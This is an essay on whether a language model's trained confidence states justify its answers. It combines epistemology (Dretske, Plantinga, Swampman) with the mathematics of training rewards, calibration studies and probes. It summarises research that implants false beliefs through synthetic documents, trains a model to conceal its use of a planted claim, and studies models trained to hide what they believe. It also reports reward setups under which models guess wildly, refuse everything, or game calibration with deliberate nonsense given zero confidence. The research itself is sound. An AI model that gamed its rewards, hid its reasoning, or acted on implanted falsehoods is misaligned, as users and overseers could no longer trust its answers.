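In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske wanted to show that the meanings of our internal states affect what we do. He contrasted this with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. Her words mean something, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant. Dretske thought that learning explains how the meanings of our internal states come to affect our behavior.

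He distinguished two kinds of cause. A triggering cause makes something happen at a particular time. A structuring cause explains why a trigger of that kind has that effect rather than another. When a room cools and the furnace comes on, the drop in temperature is the triggering cause, and the electrician's wiring of the thermostat to the furnace is the structuring cause. If she had wired it to the garage door, the same drop would have opened the door. In the toy version of the model, a familiar name triggers the answer, and the structuring cause is whatever set the weight to −1.

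Dretske's account can be put in four steps:

1. An internal state indicates some condition. A jay, for example, has a visual state that occurs when it sees a monarch butterfly.
2. Learning gives the state control over behaviour because it indicates that condition. The jay eats a poisonous monarch and is sick, and from then on the state makes it turn away.
3. The state now has the function of indicating the condition, so it can be wrong, as when the jay avoids a harmless butterfly that looks like a monarch.
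4. What the state indicates therefore helps to explain the behaviour. If the state hadn't indicated monarchs, the jay wouldn't have learned to turn away when it occurred.

In version A, the familiarity state indicated that an answer would be right, and for that reason training linked it to answering. The state's relation to the truth is therefore part of the structuring cause. In version B, the state indicates right answers just as well, but this had nothing to do with how the weight became −1, so it plays no part in the explanation, like the meaning of the soprano's words. In version C, the state indicated both that an answer would be right and that it would sound sure, but only its relation to sounding sure explains the link.

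This is the clearest sense so far in which a state can lead to a true output, but not because of its relation to the truth. But Dretske was explaining behaviour, not justification. A jay that happens to fall ill after eating a wholesome beetle may learn to avoid beetles. What its visual state indicates would then explain why it avoids them, even though they are good food. Similarly, the familiarity state could be the reason the model answers without being a good reason to answer. We would still need to know how often the answers are right.

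Critics also object that only past indications could have affected the wiring, so when the model answers a question about a new novelist, the answer depends only on the present state and the present weights. Dretske could accept this, because a structuring cause is often long past. The electrician's work still explains why the furnace comes on, even if she died years ago. But this may disappoint someone who wants the present state itself to support the answer.

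Whether a model's state passes Dretske's test also depends on whether training is more like an individual's learning or the evolution of a species. He held that natural selection explains why there are moths that dodge bats but not why a particular moth does so. That moth inherited its wiring and learned nothing about bats, so Dretske denied that it dodges them for a reason. If training is more like evolution, even version A's familiarity state fails his test.

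### What a faculty is for

On theories of proper function, evolution can also give a thing its function. Ruth Millikan developed one such theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is how earlier hearts helped their owners survive and leave descendants with hearts. A thing can have a function that it rarely performs. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though most never do.

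Alvin Plantinga appeals to design instead, whether its source is God or evolution. In his Gifford Lectures, he argues that organisms, like tyres and radios, are supposed to work in certain ways. A body's design covers how it should respond to an attack by microbes, but not to a huge boulder. A person's cognitive "design plan" covers how she should respond when something looks red to her. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), Plantinga set out conditions for warrant, the quality that turns true belief into knowledge. The faculties that produce the belief must be working properly in a suitable environment, and the relevant part of the design plan must be aimed at truth and be good at achieving it. Plantinga includes the condition about truth because some faculties have other aims. For example, if optimism helps people survive, patients who are too optimistic about recovering may have minds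 that are working properly.

Graham (2014), in *Against Inferential Reliabilism*, argues that origins matter by criticizing Lyons, who had said that Norman's mistake is to form a belief without inference when it needs inferential support. Graham makes Norman a four-year-old with a random mutation that gives him reliably true beliefs about where the president is. Norman does nothing with these beliefs and never gets feedback. Graham then adds a girl, Normala, who sees that a surface is round. A similar mutation makes this justified belief cause another, also reliably true, about where the president is. Her new belief has inferential support of a kind but seems no better than Norman's.

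Lyons can exclude Normala too, because he requires basic inferences to come from systems with the right origin. But Graham concludes that origin was what mattered all along, and complains that Lyons doesn't explain why learning and innate constraints should matter. The complaint is fair, since a mutation can be innate and people can learn nonsense. In other work, Graham offers his own explanation, which is that a process justifies beliefs when its function is to produce true beliefs reliably and it is working normally. It has that function because its past success in producing them explains why it still exists.

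If training is a kind of selection, Version A does well on all of these theories, since its link exists because it led to right answers. Version B does badly. On Plantinga's theory, its answers come from a malfunction because the plan was for the model to decline, even though the fault made the model more useful.

The theories that appeal to selection and the one that appeals to design give different results for version C. On the selection theories, the link's function is to produce answers that sound sure, because that is what training selected. But the developers may have wanted correct answers and told the raters to reward them. If so, the design was aimed at truth but was poor, at least for questions about politicians. On Plantinga's theory, version C would then be like a badly designed altimeter rather than an optimistic patient.

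All of these theories also imply that the first creature with a useful new faculty is less justified in relying on it than its descendants are. Suppose a mutation gives a fish the first working eye of a new type. Its descendants may be justified in believing what they see, because sight helped their ancestors survive. The first fish sees equally well, but its eye has no history of success. If we find it hard to believe that the first fish is less justified than its great-grandchildren, we have some reason to doubt that selection is what justifies them.

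### Swampman and the copied model

Donald Davidson described a more extreme case in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, which he called Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson argued that Swampman does not recognise anyone, because it has never met them, and that it does not mean anything by its words.

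Ernest Sosa used the case against Plantinga's theory. When Swampman steps around a puddle, it seems very odd to say that nothing justifies him in believing that the puddle is there. Defenders of proper function can accept this result, as Millikan did when she denied that Swampman has any beliefs. They can argue that intuitions formed on ordinary people mislead us here, because everyone we meet has a past. History also matters elsewhere. A perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money, and if lightning assembled a car whose fuel needle never moved, it would be hard to say that the gauge was broken, because nobody had made it to measure anything. Defenders can also concede more and reply that Swampman would soon acquire functions, because his habits of perception would begin to have the right kind of history if they persisted because they kept him out of puddles.

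The corresponding case for a model is a file of random numbers that happens to match version A's weights exactly. It raises the same problem as Swampman, although such a match is extremely unlikely. Even a network with only 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2<sup>16,000</sup> possible settings.

An ordinary copy is different because its numbers were copied from version A's. Nearly every model in use is a copy, since developers train a model once and load the finished weights onto many machines. On Millikan's theory, copies can inherit functions from their originals, as hearts do. Copying also seems to satisfy Goldman's requirement easily, because it resembles a conditionally reliable inference in yielding a reliable method whenever the original was reliable. By the same principle, a copy of version B shouldn't have a better pedigree than version B.

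Dretske's theory has more trouble with copies. A new copy hasn't learned anything itself, so it seems to be in the same position as the moth. But it would be strange if the familiarity state could be a reason only in the data centre where the model was trained. The best reply is probably that the learner is the set of weights, not the machine that stores it. People keep what they have learned as their bodies replace their molecules, and weights seem to keep it just as well when they are copied.

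| Account | A | B | C | Copy of A | Chance duplicate of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability alone | Passes | Passes | Depends on the questions | Passes | Passes |
| Acquired methods (Goldman) | Passes | Fails | Depends on the subjects | Passes | Fails |
| Learned control (Dretske) | Passes if training is learning | Fails | Fails | Disputed | Fails |
| Function from selection | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
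| Function from design | Passes | Fails | Poor design | Passes | Fails |

Version B's result could change even if its weights don't. Suppose the developers notice that the faulty model does unusually well, test it on thousands of questions and decide to release it. The link began as an accident, but it is now in use because it leads to right answers. On a theory like Millikan's, copies that the developers make for this reason could have a function that the first faulty model lacked. Goldman could say that testing models and keeping the good ones is a reliable way to get reliable models. This makes the appeal to origins more flexible, but it also suggests that we really wanted some assurance that the link's success isn't a fluke.

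### "You only believe that because you were trained to"

People also use origins to attack beliefs. Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* gives examples such as "you're just an atheist because you were raised by atheists". G. A. Cohen raised the worry in his Gifford Lectures by imagining twins who grew up apart and came to hold opposite convictions. He thought that an imaginary twin should trouble us as much as a real one if we believe what we were raised to believe. The remark that a language model says something only because of its training is true of nearly everything the model says, but it isn't always a criticism.

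Schoenfield's *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily* (2023) contains a useful test. To regard a belief as arbitrary, in her sense, is to think that one would have been equally likely to form it whether or not it was true:

Pr(I form the belief that p | p) = Pr(I form the belief that p | not-p)

and likewise for forming the belief that not-p. In one of her examples, one coin decides whether a wall will be red or blue, and another decides how it will look. The way the wall looks then has no connection with its colour. Schoenfield explains why it is better to stay at 50% confidence than to trust such an appearance. Someone who is 50% confident would rather stay there than move to 80%, and would also rather stay there than move to 20%. So she has no reason to let a coin choose between them. The argument assumes a particular way of caring about accuracy, on which people expect their own degree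 of confidence to do better than any other.

By this test, an answer isn't arbitrary just because it results from training. The model's answer is that Ibsen was born in Skien because its training text gives Skien as his birthplace, and the text does so largely because he was born there. If he had been born in Bergen, most of the text would have given Bergen, and so would the model's answer. A false story about a politician is different if people would have repeated it just as confidently whether or not it was true.

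Cohen could only imagine a disagreeing twin, but developers can build one by training a second model on text altered to place Ibsen's birth in Bergen. That model would probably answer "Bergen", but this would only show that a model's answer depends on its training text. To cast doubt on the first model's answer, developers would need some reason to think that its training text would have been the same even if Ibsen had been born somewhere else.

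How much should a person's confidence change on learning where an answer came from? *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* contains a formula for an instrument that reads either "p" or "not-p". Let r be the probability that the reading is right, and suppose that r is the same whichever is true. Then:

Pr(p | the instrument reads "p") = Pr(p) × r / [Pr(p) × r + (1 − Pr(p)) × (1 − r)]

Suppose a user is 40% confident that a politician once studied law, and the model's output is that he did. If she takes r to be 0.9, her confidence should rise to 0.36/0.42, or about 86%. She then learns that the model's training rewarded confident-sounding answers, and concludes that it does no better than chance on questions about politicians. With r at 0.5, the formula gives 0.20/0.50, so her confidence should return to 40%, not 50%. If she has reason to set r at 0.4, her confidence should fall to about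 31%, because the answer is then slight evidence against the claim.

Learning about a state's origin should lower our confidence in an answer when it lowers our estimate of how reliable that answer is. For version A, it shouldn't. For version B, it depends on what else we know. If we have heard about the disk fault but seen no test results, we should expect the link to be useless, since such faults rarely do any good. If we have seen the model do well on a large and varied test, we can mostly ignore the fault for the kinds of question the test covered. For version C, our confidence should fall when the question is about a politician.

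This treats the model as someone else's instrument. The challenge is harder to state when it concerns one's own reasoning. In one of Schoenfield's examples, a pilot is 50% confident she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She studies the gauges and becomes confident that she does. Ground control then tells her that she may be short of oxygen, and that pilots in this condition judge such readings no better than chance. Many philosophers think her confidence should return to 50%, even if she has reasoned perfectly.

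On the usual probabilistic picture of an ideal reasoner, it is hard to see why the pilot's lack of oxygen should matter. Before take-off, she already had a view of how likely she was to have enough fuel given those gauge readings, and her later lack of oxygen has no bearing on that. If we instead treat her judgement as an instrument reading, she must start out undecided about what the gauges support. But then the gauges don't by themselves support either conclusion, and she would be wrong to judge that they do. Schoenfield tentatively suggests that the pilot has two kinds of confidence: what she would express at once and what she would reach after careful reflection. She can base the first on the second, as she would on an expert's opinion, and stop doing so when she hears about the lack of oxygen.

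A language model might have something similar if it gives one answer immediately and another after pages of written working. If a user then warns that its working on the topic is no better than guessing, that could be a reason to return to the uncertainty of the immediate answer. But the pilot had an earlier opinion, and the formula requires one. Before training, a model's weights are random and its output is noise. If the challenge is that training produced all of its answers, the model has no earlier opinion to return to, and it can assess the challenge only by using its trained weights. A complaint about version C's raters is more limited, because it leaves the model with what it learned in pretraining.

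## The mathematics of training: which rules make confidence track truth

A procedure's training reliability is how often it produces reliable links. Developers can measure this by repeating the training, and they can partly predict it from the training rule. The rule gives every output a score, so they can use simple algebra to work out which way of answering scores highest on average and whether it involves confidence, though the algebra can't prove that training will find it.

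Here p is the chance that the model's answer to a question is right. Any particular answer is either right or wrong, so p means the share of right answers among questions that produce the same internal states in the model. In the test on writers' nationalities, for example, p was 0.9 when the familiarity state was present and 0.3 when it was absent.

### What next-word prediction rewards

In pretraining, the loss for each token is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that 80% of the passages that give Henrik Ibsen's birthplace name Skien and 20% name Bergen. If the model gives Skien a probability of q and Bergen the rest, its average loss is

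−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

This is smallest at q = 0.8, where it is about 0.50. At q = 0.99 it is about 0.93, because the passages that name Bergen then incur a large penalty. So the rule discourages overconfidence, but only about what the text contains. If Ibsen had been born in Bergen and most writers had copied a mistake, the best value of q would still be 0.8. *Innovation* (2026) makes this explicit for a mathematical framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a fact is a statement that the source of the documents can produce. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

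*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. For the set of outputs to which a model gives more than a certain probability, δ is the gap between how often the model produces them and how often they occur in the training text. If the model produces them 30% of the time and the text contains them 25% of the time, δ is 0.05, and scaling their probabilities down slightly would reduce the loss. Since training reduces the loss, δ should end up near zero. This is a weak kind of calibration, because a model that had learned nothing about language and gave every possible string the same probability would also have a δ of zero.

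Calibration of this kind brings errors with it. Kalai and Nachum's group consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Let s be the share of training examples that state a fact appearing only once, N the number of examples, and k the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/k − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

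If s is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time (0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015). The share of facts that appear once matters because it estimates how often the model will have to produce a fact that was not in its training data. Text about obscure people states their birthdays as flatly as text about famous ones, so a model that imitates the text will give a date, and nearly all possible dates are wrong. A model that always produced "I don't know" would avoid these errors but would be very bad at predicting text.

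Pretraining therefore makes the familiarity state informative, because models rarely get often-repeated facts wrong. But it does little to connect that state with declining to answer. Models have to learn that connection mainly in posttraining.

### When people rank the answers

In preference training, the part of posttraining that uses people's rankings, developers often train a second network, the reward model, to predict the ratings. What this rewards depends on which errors the raters can catch, as a simplified case makes clear. Suppose that raters approve of every confident answer except when they notice that it is wrong, and that they notice a proportion d of errors. They approve of "I don't know" a proportion h of the time. A confident answer wins approval with probability 1 − (1 − p)d, so answering pays when

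p > 1 − (1 − h)/d

If h is 0.4 and the raters notice every error, answering has the higher expected reward when p is above 0.4. If they notice 80% of errors, the threshold drops to 0.25. If they notice fewer than 60%, it drops below zero, and answering has the higher expected reward however likely the answer is to be wrong. The raters in version C notice no errors, so the expected reward for answering doesn't depend on p.

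The best-known measurement is of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI's charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, compare the model's confidence in its multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. The two matched well after pretraining but much less well after reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this as a case of calibration getting worse even as accuracy improves. It also reports that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Because the answer is equally true in both cases, its truth can't explain the extra confidence.

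More recent measurements suggest that the problem isn't peculiar to GPT-4. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared three ways of training the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Training the model to reproduce correct answers (on the open-ended tasks, mostly its own) gave an error of only 0.034. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap by improving accuracy but didn't fix the underlying fault, and direct training on preferences followed a similar pattern. According to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), one remedy is to calibrate the reward model itself, so that it stops encouraging overconfidence.

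### Right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know"

When a program can check the answers, developers don't need raters. The simplest rule gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and declining earns none, so guessing has the higher average score at any confidence above zero. Even someone with no idea of a person's birthday gains 1/365 of a point, on average, by naming a date.

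Kalai and Nachum's group think this explains why models still make things up after posttraining. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", and developers want their models to do well on such tests. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, keeps this argument. The incentive certainly exists, but the argument doesn't measure how many of models' false answers are due to it.

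This rule couldn't have produced version A. When researchers forced the model to answer questions about unfamiliar names, it still got 50 out of 500 right, so the rule would have reinforced answering for those names too. Version A's training must have penalized wrong answers.

Suppose that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. Answering beats declining when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

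Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Expanding and cancelling −pt leaves p > t, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9.

We can apply this to the test on nationalities, in which the model got 360 of 400 answers right with the familiarity state and 180 of 600 without it.

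| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Score if it always answers | Score if it answers only when the state is present | Score if it never answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 540 | 360 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 425 | 350 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −840 | 240 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 19 | −8,200 | −400 | 0 |

With no penalty or a small one, the best policy ignores the familiarity state and answers everything. For any threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, the best policy answers only when the state is present. Training that finds this policy makes answering depend on the state because the state separates right answers from wrong ones. With a threshold above 0.9, the state isn't a reliable enough sign of a right answer, so the best policy never answers.

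The result also depends on which questions the training includes. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that answering when confidence is above t is the best policy, assuming the model's confidence is already calibrated. If politicians' names also produce the familiarity state, but only 40% of the answers about them are right, each answer loses 1.4 points on average when the penalty is 3. That would weaken the link, or split it by topic, but only if the training included enough questions about politicians.

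A fixed penalty teaches a model only one confidence threshold for answering. For example, *TIAR* (2026) shows that the common scheme of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining sets the threshold at 0.5. Kalai and Nachum's group propose stating the threshold in the instructions for each question, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes how to train a single model to follow such targets. To do this well, a model needs something that rises and falls with p, the probability that its answer is right, and not just a signal that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

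Training doesn't always find the policy that would score best. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to each question, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. Early on, many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals, so training strengthens the refusals. *KARL* (2026) describes how this can lead a model to refuse everything. Once every answer in a group is a refusal, they all score the same, and training strengthens none of them.

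Training can also make a model decline too often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct declined 41% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. The same reward made the smaller Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct decline every question. The method failed on open-ended questions because the models produced "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

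### Scoring the confidence itself

Instead of rewarding or penalising the decision to answer, developers can have the model report a confidence q and score that. The Brier score is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. So the best report is the actual probability of being right. If p is 0.9, the expected score is 0.09 for reporting 0.9, 0.10 for reporting certainty, and 0.25 for reporting 0.5.

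If the Brier score is used alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) closes this loophole by giving 1 point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p honestly, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². Suppose a writer is Norwegian with probability 0.7 and Danish with probability 0.3. "Norwegian" then earns 0.49 on average, "Danish" earns 0.09 and a nonsense answer with zero confidence earns nothing, so the rule favours the most likely answer as well as the honest report.

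Other scores also make it best to report confidence honestly, but they can still favour a deliberately wrong answer over an honest attempt. The logarithmic score penalises a reported confidence q by −log q when the answer is right and −log(1 − q) when it is wrong. If the most likely answer has only a 0.3 chance of being right, an honest attempt earns about −0.31 points on average, while deliberate nonsense given with zero confidence earns zero. Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next. With the logarithmic score, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02.

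The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. The researchers trained it on 20,000 questions that each came with eight paragraphs, and removed none, one or both of the two needed for the answer. They compared their reward with the ordinary one, which scores only correctness, on a test where all the evidence was present and on six other sets of questions.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other question sets |
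|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The added term barely reduced accuracy and made the stated confidence far more trustworthy. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. But the error on other kinds of question was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

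In these experiments the model stated its confidence after its answer, so the stated number couldn't have guided the answer. The reward is the same whether an accurate report comes from an internal state that also helped produce the answer or from a separate assessment of the finished text. Under a penalty for wrong answers, in contrast, the model does well only if something that predicts correctness affects whether it answers. But *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) recommends scoring reported confidence because training with such penalties can stall, so we learn less from the method that is easier to train about what guides the answer.

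It also matters when researchers measure confidence. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems in several ways. They measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured a few possible next tokens. They then calculated how often the model's confidence at the very start was higher for a problem it solved than for one it failed, with 0.5 as chance. The original model scored 0.594. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, it scored 0.320, so it tended to be more confident about problems it would fail.

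Unlike early confidence, confidence over the completed solution tracked correctness. When Li and colleagues took a vote among only the most confident tenth of the solutions for each problem, the same trained model's accuracy rose to 62.8%, from 57.4% with all the solutions voting. The reward had scored only final answers, so nothing in it kept early confidence aligned with correctness. An observer who knew about the reversal could still use early confidence by treating a low value as a sign that the answer was right. But a model that declined to answer whenever its early confidence was low would mostly decline problems it would have solved.

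Developers can also base rewards on a model's confidence before it reasons. *CALIBER* (2026) scored this early confidence against the model's success rate over several attempts at the same question, and its later confidence against whether the particular attempt was right.

### Facts that researchers implant

All of these rules reward some connection with the truth, even if only with what people believe to be true. Researchers can also train a model to accept a claim they have chosen regardless of its truth, which is the nearest experimental counterpart to Truetemp's surgery. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this to Llama 3.3 70B with 24 false claims. The claims ranged from the plausible, such as an invented news event, to the absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

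The study compared three methods of trying to make a model believe a false claim. The first put a persuasive description of the claim in the instructions. The second changed selected weights directly. The third trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the claim were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The study then tested whether the model used the claim in other tasks, whether it stuck to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal states for the claim resembled those for true statements. For example, a model that really believes cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should also program a smart oven to 450°F and estimate higher repair costs for bakeries.

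Direct editing did worst, often changing one statement but not its consequences. Instructions worked well until someone challenged the model. Claims learned through training on documents mostly survived a debate with another model, longer reasoning, and a warning that the model had just been trained on something false. Absurd claims survived less often. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text.

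The internal states showed a similar pattern, with a standard truth probe usually classifying the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes to find the false ones. The probes found most of them, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events. Finding a claim didn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the invented documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have detected that difference.

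So a plausible implanted fact can behave much like an ordinary one and look like one inside the model. But the same procedure implants both true and false claims, and does not itself favour the true ones. A true claim implanted this way is rather like Lyons's belief about Sacagawea, which resulted from an itch and could never be wrong.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) generalized the process. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, each preceded by the claim itself in a labelled field. When they then put a new claim in the field, the model often treated it as existing knowledge. On simple questions about new claims, it acted on the claim without citing the field 86% of the time, compared with 9% before training. When the original model processed such claims, a reading of its activations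 turned up words such as "false" and "wrong", but these no longer stood out after training. The trained model abandoned claims under pressure more often than models trained on a single claim. Its answers based on the field are also only as reliable as the person who fills it in.

Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to stop the model from mentioning the field. They warn that this makes their results harder to trust, because it rewards the behaviour they use as a sign of belief. Version C has the same problem, because rewarding answers that sound sure makes sounding sure a worse sign of knowledge. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) raise a more basic doubt. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might sincerely believe it, or might have learned the words as a reflex. They examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to conceal something,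 and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

### Reliable states and reliable training

Developers have to measure training reliability by counting how many models reach some standard of process reliability, because an average can mislead. Suppose one procedure yields 20 models that are each right 85% of the time when they answer, and another yields 17 that are always right and three that are always wrong. Both average 85%. If the standard is 80%, the first procedure has a training reliability of 100% and the second 85%. If the standard is 90%, the first drops to 0% and the second stays at 85%.

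*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) comes close to such a measurement. Researchers trained six models to reproduce answers from three datasets and applied 12 measures of confidence, giving 216 combinations. Calibration got worse in 110 of them between the first and last pass through the training data, though only two of these changes were statistically significant. Results also varied considerably between runs that differed only in their random starting point. On these figures, a developer who trains one model this way and finds its confidence well calibrated has a reliable state, but can't assume that the procedure would produce another reliable one. Version B is a clearer case, because its link works well even though such faults rarely produce one that does.

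In the reverse case, a reliable training procedure produces a model with an unreliable link. This happened in a few models when the developers repeated version A's training. In such a model, training might have strengthened the tendency to answer after a run of lucky guesses about unfamiliar names.

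## Studies that read internal states: evidence for an observer

A developer can record a model's internal states while it answers questions and see what those states predict, however the model was trained. Researchers mostly do this with probes.

### How a probe works

At each layer of a language model, the activations for a token form a list of numbers, h, which is often several thousand numbers long. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If the probe predicts whether the model's answer will be right, its formula is

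P(right | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where w is the list of the probe's weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88.

To train the probe, researchers ask the model questions, record h each time and mark the answers right or wrong. An algorithm then adjusts w and b, leaving the model's own weights alone, until the probe gives high probabilities to right answers and low ones to wrong answers. Researchers often penalise large weights in w to make it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples, as in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026). They then test the probe on new questions, ideally about a different subject.

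A simpler method is to average the activations that preceded right answers, average those that preceded wrong ones, and use the difference as w. Suppose that h had only two numbers, and that the averages were (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and the midpoint between the averages is (2.5, 1). The score of a new state is how far it lies from the midpoint in the direction of w:

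score(h) = (h − midpoint) · w / length of w

For h = (3, 3), the score is (0.5 × 3 + 2 × 4)/5 = 1.9. This is positive, so the state is more like those that preceded right answers.

Most studies measure a probe's success by its AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. In the test on writers' nationalities, the familiarity state by itself had an AUROC of about 0.79, because it was present for 67% of the right answers and 9% of the wrong ones.

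A high AUROC shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, because the researchers chose w and the model may contain nothing that computes the same sum. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained two probes on the same model's states, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe was right more often than the model. But it had learned from an answer key, so the model may not have worked out everything that the probe got right.

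### Predicting whether an answer will be right

In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues used a probe to predict whether a model could answer a question, but the models were proprietary and the researchers released no code. Other early probes classified complete statements as true or false. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Collin Burns and colleagues did this without labels showing which statements were true, while Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used labelled statements. In later work, probes trained on one task failed on others, but training on more than 40 varied datasets improved transfer.

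*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) revisits Kadavath's question with six open models of 7 to 70 billion weights. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of each question, before the model began its answer, and trained difference-of-means probes on general trivia. They compared each probe with the model's stated confidence and with a separate classifier given only the question text. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

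| Test questions | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The probe transferred well to other factual questions but was no better than guessing on the word problems. Training it on 160 examples was enough for fairly good results. When models produced "I don't know" without being instructed to, the probe's scores were usually very low.

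The highest and lowest scores suggest that the probe may have been picking up something like the familiarity state. For the model Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring right answers included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, while right answers about less famous actors and film-makers had some of the lowest scores. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers put A. A. Milne's birth in 1892 instead of 1882.

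### What else a probe might be reading

A probe can also succeed by reading something trivial, such as the length of the prompt. Activations reflect this length, and longer programming tasks tend to be harder. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), length alone predicted with an AUROC of 0.66 whether a model's code would pass its tests. After the researchers removed the part of the activations that length could explain linearly, the probe still reached 0.88.

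A probe might detect only that a question concerns events after the model's training ended, or that its subject is obscure. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore tests probes separately on questions about earlier events and on questions about obscure subjects. Obscurity would be a confounding factor for researchers looking for a state that assesses the answer, but someone who only wants to know when to trust the model can use obscurity like any other sign.

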